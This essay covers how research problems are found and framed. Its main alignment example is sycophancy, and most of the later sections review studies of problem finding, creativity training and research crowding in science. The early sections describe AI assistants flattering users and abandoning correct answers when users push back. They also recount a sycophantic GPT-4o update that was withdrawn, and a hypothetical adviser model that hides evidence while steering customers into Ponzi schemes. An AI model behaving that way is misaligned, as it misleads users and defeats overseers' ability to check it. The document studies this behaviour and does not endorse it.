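# Finding and Formulating Problems in AI Alignment Research

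## What does it mean to find and formulate a research problem?

Before researchers can answer a question, they have to notice something worth investigating, state it as a question, and decide that it deserves the next few months more than other questions do. These early steps matter a good deal in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because the hard part is often working out what to measure.

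Research can be divided into four steps. Problem finding means noticing something worth investigating that nobody has yet posed as a question. Problem formulation means turning that vague concern into a question specific enough that it is clear what would count as an answer. Problem choice means deciding to spend time on one formulated problem rather than another. Problem solving is the work people usually picture as research, such as experiments, proofs and analysis. In practice the steps overlap, and researchers often return to earlier ones. Separate names are still useful because a person can do one step well and another badly.

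### One worry, four stages

Take the worry that a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares the people who train powerful AI models to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés and must judge applicants by a work trial the child designs. Some applicants are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy now, and they may well ruin the company. A model rewarded whenever human evaluators approve of its behaviour could turn out the same way. For example, a financial adviser model might steer customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. Identifying this possible failure is an example of problem finding. The essay contains no experiment, and Cotra granted that if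 such a model hid the evidence well enough, it was unclear how anyone could tell.

*The method of problems versus the method of topics* (Eidlin, 2011) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's view that every problem arises from the discovery that something is wrong with our supposed knowledge. In this case, the supposed knowledge was that an answer people rate highly is a good answer.

People often discover a research problem while working on something else. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1987) recalled a student project from 1935 on how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. Economics had taught him to expect that officials would split the budget so that the next dollar spent on upkeep did as much good as the next dollar spent on activity leaders. Simon saw no sign of anyone reasoning that way and could not see how they would. He then spent fifty-two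 years studying how people decide when they cannot meet the conditions of economic theory. This is one man's recollection after half a century, but it is fairly clear how he found the problem. He needed the training in economics to find the officials' behaviour surprising, and the observations to doubt the theory.

Cotra's worry could not yet be tested. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) credited it as one of their starting points in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and formulated several testable questions, each covering only part of it. One was whether an assistant will give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. They put factual questions to five AI assistants, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the assistant respond, and then asked for a final answer. This makes the question measurable by how often a correct first answer turns into a wrong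 one. They also asked whether an assistant praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it, and whether it goes along with a user who credits a famous poem to the wrong poet.

A clear question may still not be worth answering. According to *From Topics to Questions*, a textbook chapter, a question raises a problem if leaving it unanswered keeps us from knowing something more important. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, whom Cronin quotes in *When is a Problem a Research Problem?*, defined problem choice in 1978 as an individual scientist's decision to carry out a programme of research on a related set of problems. Sharma and colleagues chose to study sycophancy for two reasons. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used artificial set-ups, so nobody knew whether assistants in public use behaved this way. Developers also typically trained assistants on human ratings, so a flaw in the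 ratings could affect many products at once.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some expert testers reported before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The test results OpenAI did have looked good, so it launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had not decided to turn the testers' observation into a question and measure the answer, although a workable formulation had been public since 2023.

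The last stage is the experiment. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, for example, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, challenged each answer with 11 messages of varying force, and measured the average share of answers that flipped from right to wrong. For OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the share was 12% after training on example answers and 32% after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

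Small details in how a problem is formulated affect what such a number means. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that the model still answers correctly after the researchers swap the answer options, which excludes lucky guesses. It gives no rate for a second set of questions, because a program had to invent the wrong answers and the rate would have depended partly on how well the program did so.

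### When the experiment exposes the question

Later experiments have shown that the question itself only roughly matched the worry, so there was more left to do than collect numbers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a flip rate mixes two quantities. One is the model's initial lead, meaning how much more probable it makes its own answer than the one the user suggests:

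lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The other is the push, which is how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model has a lead of 4 and gets a push of 3, so it keeps its answer. A second model has a lead of 1 and gets a push of 1.5, so it flips. The first model looks more resistant by flip rate, although the user moved it twice as far.

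A low flip rate can also be a flaw. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But Opus 5 followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Part of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery may therefore be a general tendency to keep its original answer, which measuring only responses to users would not have revealed.

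The original question also left things out. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over longer conversations, notes that the founding studies mainly measured whether a final answer or opinion changes. They did not score flattery or advice separately, or distinguish sympathy for a user's concern from endorsement of an unsupported claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) similarly criticises studies that record only whether the model changes its answer, because if a model keeps its answer but apologises for it, the score doesn't reflect the apology. Sharma and colleagues themselves called it a nuanced question how far a model should defer to a user who disagrees. These gaps don't make the original experiment a mistake, but they do mean that formulation is rarely finished when the experiment starts.

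### Ill-structured problems and ill-posed questions

The problem "Build an assistant that does not tell people what they want to hear" has no agreed test for when it has been solved. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) gives good reasons to think this is not a defect in the problem.

Simon listed six features that make a problem well structured. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent the problem's possible states, the permitted moves between them and any relevant knowledge; that these representations match the real world, if the problem involves acting on it; and that all this takes a feasible amount of computation and search. An ill-structured problem is any problem that lacks one or more of these features.

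Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget, but there is no test yet for a good design, and nobody could list in advance all the structures and materials the architect might consider. The architect therefore divides the job into parts. Designing a heating system that keeps the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside is a fairly well-structured problem, and so are many of the other parts when the architect reaches them, although the design as a whole is ill structured. Simon thought the same of chess, where the "best move" is defined in principle but no player can compute it in practice. He suggested that problems are hardly ever well structured when people first encounter them, and that they acquire their structure while people prepare them for a solver.

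Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, but he did not accept that all the real work lies there. If it did, he argued, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be difficult, since the later ones come with their structure already in place.

Breaking a problem up is risky because the parts interact, and a solution to one can undo a solution to another. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions telling models not to defer to users, the flip rate fell, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two drops were closely related (a correlation of 0.87).

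The architect can fill in the missing structure of a problem as the work proceeds, but an ill-posed question can't be answered as stated. It rests on a false assumption, lacks needed information, or does not fix what would count as an answer. One example is "At which stage of training does sycophancy arise?", which different studies had answered with three different stages. Yao and colleagues measured 13 versions of open models, from the raw text predictor to the released assistant, and found two behaviours with different histories. Every raw model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version that had gone through assistant training. The question had assumed a single behaviour with a single origin. More experiments on it as stated would probably have produced more disagreement,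 but each of the two questions that replaced it has an answer.

### Research taste

Researchers often call the skill behind good projects "research taste". Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Others use the term more broadly, to mean the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions, experiments and approaches are worth pursuing. The broader sense is more useful here.

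In that sense, taste covers all of problem choice and some of the other three stages. Researchers use it in finding problems when they decide that an oddity deserves a second look, in formulating them when they choose between versions of a question, and in solving them each time they decide which experiment to run next or whether to give up. It does not include the skill of running the experiment well, so someone with excellent taste may still write bad code.

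Research taste is slow to learn because feedback is sparse. Olah observes that it often takes months to find out whether an idea was any good, so a researcher gets only a few data points a year. One of his remedies is to have a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. These ratings are a less reliable signal than the results of trying the ideas, but a researcher can get many more of them.

### Why the choice is harder in alignment

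Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Developers make modern AI by training a large network until it scores well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult because there are usually several ways to score well. Cotra gives the example of a network that sees many red objects of one shape, all with the same made-up name. People would assume that the name refers to the shape, but the network will probably learn the colour, and its training score will be the same either way.

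Alignment researchers test how models behave, examine their internal workings, and look for training and oversight methods that would still work on stronger systems. They disagree widely about how much is left to do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is quite positive about current models but very worried about future ones. It argues that alignment would be at the trivial end of the difficulty scale if the whole task were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. Cotra reports opinions ranging from the risk being "essentially made up" to near-certain extinction. People who disagree that much about the danger will also disagree about which problems are important.

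Even researchers who agree on the danger have trouble telling whether they have chosen a good problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) contrasts alignment with research that aims to make models more capable. In capabilities research, a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats, and the benchmark generally measures something close to what the team cares about. Alignment researchers want to know whether an advanced model would take harmful, unintended actions in real use, and they can't safely test this by putting the model where it could do serious damage.

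So researchers work on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the property they care about. Honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker, safer models are all proxies, and the flip rate is a proxy for sycophancy. Other fields use proxies too. Cronin complains that library researchers measure how long a document is in front of a reader, which shows nothing about what the reader got out of it. A poor proxy is a more urgent problem in alignment than in library research, because AI systems could become dangerous while researchers look for a better one.

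Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment, unlike most of science, may not be able to rely on correcting its mistakes later. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that an aether carried light waves, and later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. In alignment, an over-optimistic judgement could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone catches the error. They also say that steering research, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the work as a whole is broad enough, lacks clear criteria and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. They write mainly about research by AI agents, but say that humans also make these errors when they do the work.

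How much the choice of problem matters depends on whether the problems of current AI systems resemble those of future ones. The GPT-4o episode went about as well as such a failure can, because users were exposed to the fault for only a few days, the company noticed it, and an earlier version was ready to restore. The optimists Cotra describes expect many more such chances to practise on milder versions of the hard problems, in which case a poor choice of problem would waste some time. Her pessimists expect few chances to practise on the hardest problems, especially deliberate deception. If they are right, a researcher could work on the wrong problem for years while seeing only improving scores.

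## What do studies show about how people find problems?

Psychologists began studying problem finding in the 1960s by watching art students draw. Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had concluded from anecdotes about creative scientists that they stood out less for solving problems than for noticing new ones and stating them in a way that could lead to a solution. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, then a doctoral student in the same department, wanted better evidence. Csikszentmihalyi (2014) explains in *The Systems Model of Creativity* that drawing suited the study because an observer can follow a picture from blank paper to finished work, including false starts, without relying on the artist's memory.

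### Art students and a table of objects

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. A presented problem is fully stated, and someone already knows the method and the correct answer, as with a school textbook exercise. With a discovered problem, the person first has to work out what the problem is, and nobody yet knows which method will work or what would make an answer satisfactory. Many problems fall in between. A still life suits an experiment on this distinction because a student can either decide on a picture at the outset and carry out that plan, or start without a plan and look for one.

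In the study, 31 advanced students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects, including grapes, an old book, a prism and a car gearshift. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on an empty table and drew them. The researchers recorded about a dozen measures of what they called discovery-oriented behaviour, from when the student began arranging the objects until the drawing was done. For one measure, Csikszentmihalyi photographed the drawing every three minutes to see how early its final structure appeared. A panel of experts then rated the finished drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value.

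According to Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half of the students chose their objects quickly and soon had a rough outline of the final picture. The others picked objects up, turned them over, rearranged them, switched materials and erased what they had drawn. Some kept exploring for 50 minutes of a one-hour session. The experts found the explorers' drawings more original, but not better crafted.

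In interviews right after the session, students whose drawings had barely changed usually described an idea taken from art they knew, such as the despair in Munch's paintings. The explorers more often started from a personal reaction to an object. One chose the grapes because of childhood summers at an uncle's vineyard in Michigan. These students then used their first strokes to decide what to draw next.

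Exploring correlated with originality but not with craftsmanship. If the more skilful students had simply explored more and also drawn better, it should have correlated with both. But 31 people are too few to rule out that explanation. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of .40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .05 to .66, and a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about .35. The researchers also had a dozen measures to compare with three ratings, which makes it more likely that some pattern would appear by chance.

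Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, sales, dealers and museums. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, reports that the students who had explored more were far more successful, and that eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art. Sawyer calls the findings "decisive" but doesn't say how many of the other students had left, so it is hard to know how much the exploring mattered.

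A second follow-up, 18 years after graduation, made the link between ability and career look weaker. Some of the most promising students were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one ran a plumbing business. At art school, women had outscored men on the creativity tests and their teachers had rated them as more promising. Yet none of the women was exhibiting or had a professional reputation, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that a person's creativity does not by itself explain whether their work succeeds, because success also depends on the critics, dealers and other experts who judge it. For the same reason, career success is a poor test of how well somebody finds problems in any field.

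### From artists to scientists

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi expected their concepts and methods to be useful outside art, and part of the study does apply more widely. They showed that researchers can observe problem finding before any solution exists, and that these observations may predict something about the finished work. Generalizing much further would be rash, because a still life has no wrong answer, whereas a scientist's question can be highly original and still rest on a false assumption or need an instrument that nobody has built. Exploring can also take much longer in science. An artist can try the gearshift and put it back within a few minutes, but a scientist may need months to discover that a question leads nowhere.

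Artists and scientists may also differ in personality, so a way of working that suits one group might not suit the other. *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (Kovar, 1983) describes a later study in which Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels found that artists conformed less to social norms than scientists and were more subjective and imaginative.

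Csikszentmihalyi later argued with Herbert Simon about what the distinction between presented and discovered problems means for science. Simon had a computer program that, given the right information, could reproduce in minutes discoveries that had taken scientists years, including the elliptical orbits of the planets. He concluded that creativity is just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because the original scientists had to decide which information mattered and the program did not. This is a fair objection to Simon's conclusion, but it leaves open whether deciding what matters takes a separate ability or is ordinary problem solving at an earlier stage.

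### A weak average link with creativity

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels' drawing experiment found a positive relationship between problem formulation and problem solving, but at least one study with a similar method found a negative one. Abdulla (2016) cites that study, by Bouchard and Drauden in 1976, in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding …*. Small studies often disagree by chance, so it helps to pool them.

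Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, did this with 40 published and unpublished studies from 1960 to 2015, covering 6,649 people from childhood to adulthood. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was r = .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .11 to .32. So there is probably a real link, but it is weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

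.22² ≈ .05, or about 5%

The share would be about 1% at the low end of the interval and about 10% at the high end. If scores on both measures followed a bell curve, someone in the top half for problem finding would have about a 57% chance of being in the top half for creativity, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain (high heterogeneity). The strength of the link depended on the participants' age, the subject area of the problems and how researchers scored the creativity tests. The figure of .22 is therefore better read as an average of rather different relationships than as an estimate of a single one.

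Part of the trouble may be that researchers use "problem finding" for several different activities, including discovering that something is wrong and sharpening a problem that someone else has pointed out. Abdulla and Cramond (2019), in *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy*, found at least 13 terms for finding a problem across 199 articles, and only a few of the articles tried to distinguish the terms. In the meta-analysis, results did not differ significantly by term, although one term can cover several different tasks.

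A bigger limitation is that many of these studies measure creativity with a test rather than by what people have achieved. It is usually a test of divergent thinking, which means producing many varied ideas for one prompt. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) gave such tests to 90 sixth-grade pupils in two schools. The pupils listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush in one test, and things an abstract figure might represent in another. For the problem-finding test, they listed as many problems as they could, real or imaginary, on topics such as their friends and schoolmates.

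Scores on the uses test and the problem test were closely related, with correlations between .55 and .76. Scores on the figures test correlated with problem finding only between .14 and .31. If problem finding and creative thinking were closely linked in general, the correlation probably wouldn't drop this much when the prompt changed from a word to a picture. The uses test and the problem test may both partly measure how readily a child writes long lists about everyday things.

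The number of problems a pupil listed correlated at .96 or higher with the pupil's originality score, so the originality score added almost nothing to the count. But the count can be a misleading measure of quality. In two earlier studies summarised by Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, people with higher divergent-thinking scores listed more problems, but the quality of those problems was, if anything, slightly lower. Quality matters far more than quantity to a researcher who will spend the next year on one question.

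### Unexpected results in the laboratory

To see how scientists find problems, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year watching them work in four molecular biology laboratories. For the first four months he got to know the people, sat in on meetings, and read grant proposals and draft papers, so that he could work out which conversations were likely to produce new ideas and record them.

One reason for studying scientists at work was that psychology experiments had given conflicting answers about how people respond to surprising results. Baker (1994) analysed four meetings of a prominent immunology laboratory and pointed out that many experiments had found that people working on science-like tasks ignore results that contradict their hypothesis, while other research had found that people concentrate on them. Participants in the first kind of experiment have little at stake and usually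 no colleagues to argue with, so they may not be a good guide to how scientists behave.

According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar analysed scientists' conversations at leading North American universities over six years and found that more than half of the experiments they discussed had given unexpected results. He saw some truth in the popular story that discoveries happen by accident, but thought laboratories had developed fairly sophisticated ways of handling the accidents. He also rejected the idea that a single revolutionary result makes scientists change their minds.

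Scientists tend to first compare an odd result with a very similar experiment, often on the same organism. The blog Mixing Memory (2005) quotes an example from Dunbar's recordings. One scientist had an unexpected band in a result. A colleague who had seen a similar band and managed to get rid of it suspected that the material had degraded. The first scientist used the colleague's method and solved the problem.

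If more than half of all results are unexpected, a laboratory can't treat each one as a potential discovery. Quick comparisons of this kind filter out most of the false alarms, but they could also filter out a real anomaly that looks like a familiar fault. It is hard to estimate how often this happens from recordings of meetings, because nobody in the room knows which dismissed results would have been important.

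The mix of backgrounds in a group also seems to matter. In a passage quoted on the blog *how real science labs work* (2014), Dunbar reports that members of laboratories with varied backgrounds drew on different knowledge to suggest analogies. Where members had similar backgrounds, they tended to adjust the experiment, for instance by raising the temperature or changing a concentration, until it worked. His explanation is that ten people who know the same things can offer no more analogies than one of them could. That is plausible, but he observed only a handful of laboratories, and they will have differed in other ways too.

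### What famous cases add

Some surprises turn into important problems. Kim, Seo and Park (2013), in *An Analysis on Problem-Finding Patterns of Well-Known Creative Scientists*, studied the histories of ten famous scientists and sorted how they found their problems into five patterns. Some scientists noticed a gap or error in an existing theory, and others saw something that no theory explained. The rest drew an analogy, used a new instrument, or came across a new question while working on another project.

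Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays belongs to the second pattern. In 1895 he was passing electricity through a tube wrapped in cardboard, which should have kept any light in, when he noticed a faint glow about a metre away. He repeated the discharge several times, and the glow came back each time. He traced the glow to some barium platinocyanide and asked what could be causing it. Like the comparisons in Dunbar's laboratories, the repetitions tested whether the oddity would go away, but this time it did not.

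Two people can look at the same odd result and only one may see a problem. Chemists in the 1770s believed that burning or heating a metal released a substance called phlogiston. The chemist de Morveau showed that metals get heavier when heated in air, even though they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. He explained this by saying that the phlogiston had been buoying the metal up. Antoine Lavoisier was interested in the result but doubted the explanation. He asked whether air was involved in burning, and began the experiments that led to a new theory of combustion.

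The physicist Sadi Carnot found a question by looking for where an analogy might not hold. He compared a heat engine to a waterwheel, with heat "falling" from hot to cold as water falls from high to low. The power of a waterfall is proportional to the height of the drop. Carnot wondered whether an engine's power was likewise proportional to the drop in temperature, or whether a fall from 100 degrees to 50 might produce a different amount of power from a fall from 50 degrees to 0. The same drop turned out to give more power at lower temperatures.

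These histories show what problem finding can look like, but not which pattern works best. Kim and colleagues chose scientists who were well documented and prominent in school textbooks, and all ten had succeeded. Many other people must have pursued odd observations that turned out to be equipment faults, such as a glow from a badly wrapped tube, but hardly anyone writes their histories.

### Where scientists say their problems come from

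Another approach is to ask ordinary working scientists. Apaydın, Karaman and Baysal (2022), in *Investigating the Scientific Research Inception Process From the Perspectives of Physicists*, interviewed 19 physicists in Turkey, ten with doctorates and nine doctoral students. They turned the answers into a multiple-choice survey and sent it to 1,616 physicists, of whom 140 (about 9%) replied.

When asked where new research questions come from, 36% of the scientists chose their own previous research, the most common answer. Another 24% chose the results of leading scientists in the field, 19% chose existing theories and laws, and about 13% chose the influence of an adviser. (The published table gives 23% for advisers, but that would make the answers add up to 110%, and the subgroup figures fit 13%.) Several physicists rejected all the options and wrote that more than one applied.

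Nearly half of the interviewees said that research starts with identifying a problem, and 27% said it starts with a scientific question. Only 3% said it starts with a hypothesis, which is how one Turkish science textbook for seventh-graders describes it. Some interviewees could not say how they had found their problems. One experienced theorist said "the problem finds me", and recalled coming upon the method for a doctoral dissertation at an open-air market, when the subject was always on the theorist's mind.

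That remark suggests a weakness in surveys of this kind. People may not know where their ideas came from, or may prefer one account to another. Among full professors, 22% said that new questions come from the adviser, compared with 4% of assistant professors and none of the 12 people who had a doctorate but no professorship. Perhaps professors remember a time when advisers had more influence. But professors also do most of the advising, and each side may be giving itself the credit. With groups this small, part of the gap could also be chance.

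When asked what most affects scientists as they start a piece of research, 32% of the physicists chose the availability of resources, 30% their own background and 29% their own motivation. Only one person chose colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with Dunbar's recordings, in which colleagues supplied the comparison that explained an odd result. Physics in Turkey may well be more solitary than molecular biology in North America. The survey also allowed only one answer, so colleagues could have been everybody's second choice. People may also forget a passing remark in a meeting but remember the work they did afterwards.

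In *Four Mechanisms for Finding (and Being Found by) Research Problems*, the sociologist Paul DiMaggio (2018) warns that people are very good at inventing coherent explanations for what they have done, especially when they write autobiography. To try to correct for faulty memory, he worked from a list of his publications and classified 96 of his books, chapters and articles by how he had come to the problem.

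| Mechanism | How the problem arises | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | Something puzzling in his own life | 5.3% |
| Semi-stochastic | The project he had just been working on | 45.6% |
| Stochastic | Out of the blue, often through an invitation | 32.2% |
| Crescive | A difficulty that kept returning in several projects until he had to deal with it | 6.3% |

One of his experiential problems came from observing a fifth-grade class with pupils from a rich suburb and a blue-collar town. At first, the suburban children seemed cleverer. After he got to know the class, he decided that an eager boy who always had his hand up was more anxious than gifted, and that the most sophisticated child was a silent, sullen girl from the blue-collar town. He wondered why social class had predicted his first impressions so well when it predicted the children's ability so badly. That question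 led to his dissertation. As with Simon and the Milwaukee playgrounds, he had to hold an expectation before he could discover it was wrong.

The largest group, the semi-stochastic problems, fits the physicists' most common answer. DiMaggio then tested whether some mechanisms led to more influential work, measuring influence by the logarithm of citations and controlling for each publication's age, format and topic. Publications that followed from his previous project did no better than those that came out of the blue. Invited work did worse (a coefficient of −0.551), and crescive work did much better (0.898). If he used natural logarithms, the crescive coefficient would mean about two and a half times as many citations as out-of-the-blue work.

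This is weak evidence for working on whatever keeps bothering you. 6.3% of 96 is only about six publications, and one of them, an article with Woody Powell on why organisations come to resemble one another, is the most cited of DiMaggio's career. DiMaggio also sorted the publications himself, knowing how each had turned out, and it is easy to remember a famous paper as the answer to a question that had long been on one's mind. He says there are probably no lessons to draw until someone collects similar data from a few hundred other sociologists.

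Each method misses things that another can detect. Csikszentmihalyi could record what students did before anyone knew how their drawings would turn out, including students who later gave up art. But the task took an hour and was not much like research. Dunbar's recordings captured remarks that the speakers would probably have forgotten, but not an idea that came to someone alone at a market. Surveys can cover such private moments if people remember them correctly. DiMaggio could connect the source of a problem with how the work was received, but only for one person.

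None of these studies of scientists tracked the problems that people considered and rejected. Studies that map topic choice from publication records cover far more scientists, but they also miss rejected problems because they include only finished work. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in research taste, because good judgement is partly about deciding which problems not to pursue. To measure it, researchers would have to record which problems scientists were considering and which they chose, then track the outcomes of the chosen problems and any rejected ones that other people took up.

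### Can people learn to find problems?

One physicist in the Turkish survey wrote that advisers matter at the beginning, and that scientists later start asking their own questions. If so, people get better at finding problems, but the skill might come from years of apprenticeship rather than anything a course could teach.

Csikszentmihalyi complains that schools teach children to solve the problems they are given by accepted methods, but never teach them how to find one. Earlier work by Getzels and Philip Jackson suggested that teachers may even discourage problem finding. They found that teachers much preferred highly intelligent pupils who did less well on creativity tests to highly creative pupils.

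Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and other psychologists have studied one part of the skill, problem construction, which means working out what a vague situation requires before looking for solutions. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues cite research suggesting that training in problem finding is the most effective kind of creativity training, but much of the research on creativity training is unreliable.

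In a typical study of creativity training, one group takes a course and another does not, and both then take creativity tests. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 such studies from five decades, 48 of them unpublished. On average, training raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the untrained group to about the 70th.

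They then corrected for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies that find nothing. Several correction methods gave similar estimates of the benefit, between 0.29 and 0.32 standard deviations, which would move the average person to about the 61st to 63rd percentile. These estimates are roughly 40% lower than the uncorrected one.

There are good reasons to suspect that studies of creativity training overstate its benefits. The studies in an influential 2004 review by Scott and colleagues had about 60 participants on average, whereas one common guideline for education research recommends at least 350. Small studies are likely to miss a modest effect, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. Some developers also sell the courses they evaluate, which gives them a financial reason not to report disappointing results.

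The corrected figure may still be too high. Sio and Lortie-Forgues found that many of the studies had weak methods, which probably inflated the results, and that the methods had improved little over the five decades. For comparison, a review of 747 trials of educational programmes found an average effect of 0.16. Creativity training may well help, but it would be surprising if it worked twice as well as most other programmes tried in schools.

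These problems also make it hard to say which kind of training is best. Scott and colleagues compared more than 40 features of the studies but did not separate each feature's effect from the effects of features that tend to accompany it. For example, if longer courses have fewer participants, length will look more useful than it is. Publication bias can distort such comparisons further. Problem-finding training may work best, but confirming this would require large trials that compare it directly with other training.

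Even a large gain on these tests would be weak evidence of better research. Scott and colleagues found that training improved divergent thinking and creative problem solving more than it improved the things people produced. A course that helps someone think of more uses for a toothbrush, or even list more problems at school, may not help a scientist decide which of two plausible projects is worth a year of work. Exercises meant to build research taste, such as having a mentor rate a list of ideas, at least let people practise that decision, but the creativity literature is not evidence that they work.

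## Why do scientists crowd onto familiar problems?

The physicists in the Turkish survey most often took new questions from their own earlier research, and so did DiMaggio. This is sensible for one person, but when thousands of people do it, a field may spend decades on the same few topics while others, perhaps just as important, get almost no attention. Records of millions of papers can help show whether this happens.

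### How crowded research is

Biomedical chemistry is convenient to study quantitatively because the US National Library of Medicine labels abstracts with the chemicals they mention. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million of these abstracts to build a network that grew year by year, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. They then sorted each year's links by whether they repeated a pair from earlier articles, connected two known chemicals for the first time, or involved a chemical new to the literature.

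Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new connections between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones in 1983 to 188 times by 2008. Most untried pairs are surely not worth an experiment, but if scientists had been responding to the growing range of options, the share of new links would probably have risen.

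The 85.8% figure makes the research look more repetitive than it was. It is a share of links, and an article about a new treatment may also mention several familiar chemicals, with each pair of them counting as a repeat. Also, if new ideas fail more often than familiar ones, scientists try new ideas more often than published work suggests.

Crowding can also be measured in research on human genes, because biologists have a list of the genes and can count the ones that nobody studies. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human genes and the research about them. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were only 16% of the total, but they accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Another 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. Until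 shortly before the study, nobody had followed up on a gene called C1orf106, even though it had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

Stoeger and colleagues then tried to predict how much attention each gene would get from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and how much of its RNA various tissues contain. The predicted ranking of genes correlated with the real one at 0.64, and a model with only 15 of the features did almost as well. When they added the number of publications on the equivalent genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. A gene's popularity seems to depend heavily on whether older laboratory methods could detect it easily and whether somebody had already studied its equivalent in an animal such as the mouse.

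### Why people stay on familiar ground

Career risk is probably the most obvious reason. In Foster and colleagues' data, articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for articles with at least one new link and 12.90 for articles with a new chemical. These averages cover only projects that succeeded. A project on a new chemical earns as many citations on average, counting failures as zero, if it succeeds at least 65% as often as a familiar one:

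8.38 / 12.90 ≈ 0.65

The equivalent figure for a new link is 76%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that new projects succeed that often, and concluded that familiar work is the better choice for anyone who wants citations. They may well be right, but they had no data on failed projects, so their conclusion is an informed guess.

Even if both kinds of project earned the same number of citations on average, a scientist on a short contract would have reason to avoid the new chemical. Suppose familiar projects succeed 80% of the time and new ones 52%, the break-even ratio, so that both average about 6.7 citations. The chance of two failures in a row is then 4% for familiar projects and 23% for new ones, and someone who needs a publication before the contract ends may not get a third attempt.

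Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists take the risk in the hope of recognition such as prizes. They found that articles by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry contained more new chemicals and new links than other scientists' articles did. Their explanation is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out scientists who took the risk and failed.

Career risk can't be the only thing keeping scientists on the same genes. If it were, funding for exploratory work should lead them to study a wider range. Stoeger and colleagues examined US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants that support exploratory research and do not require preliminary data. The research they funded was about as concentrated as the rest of the literature, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

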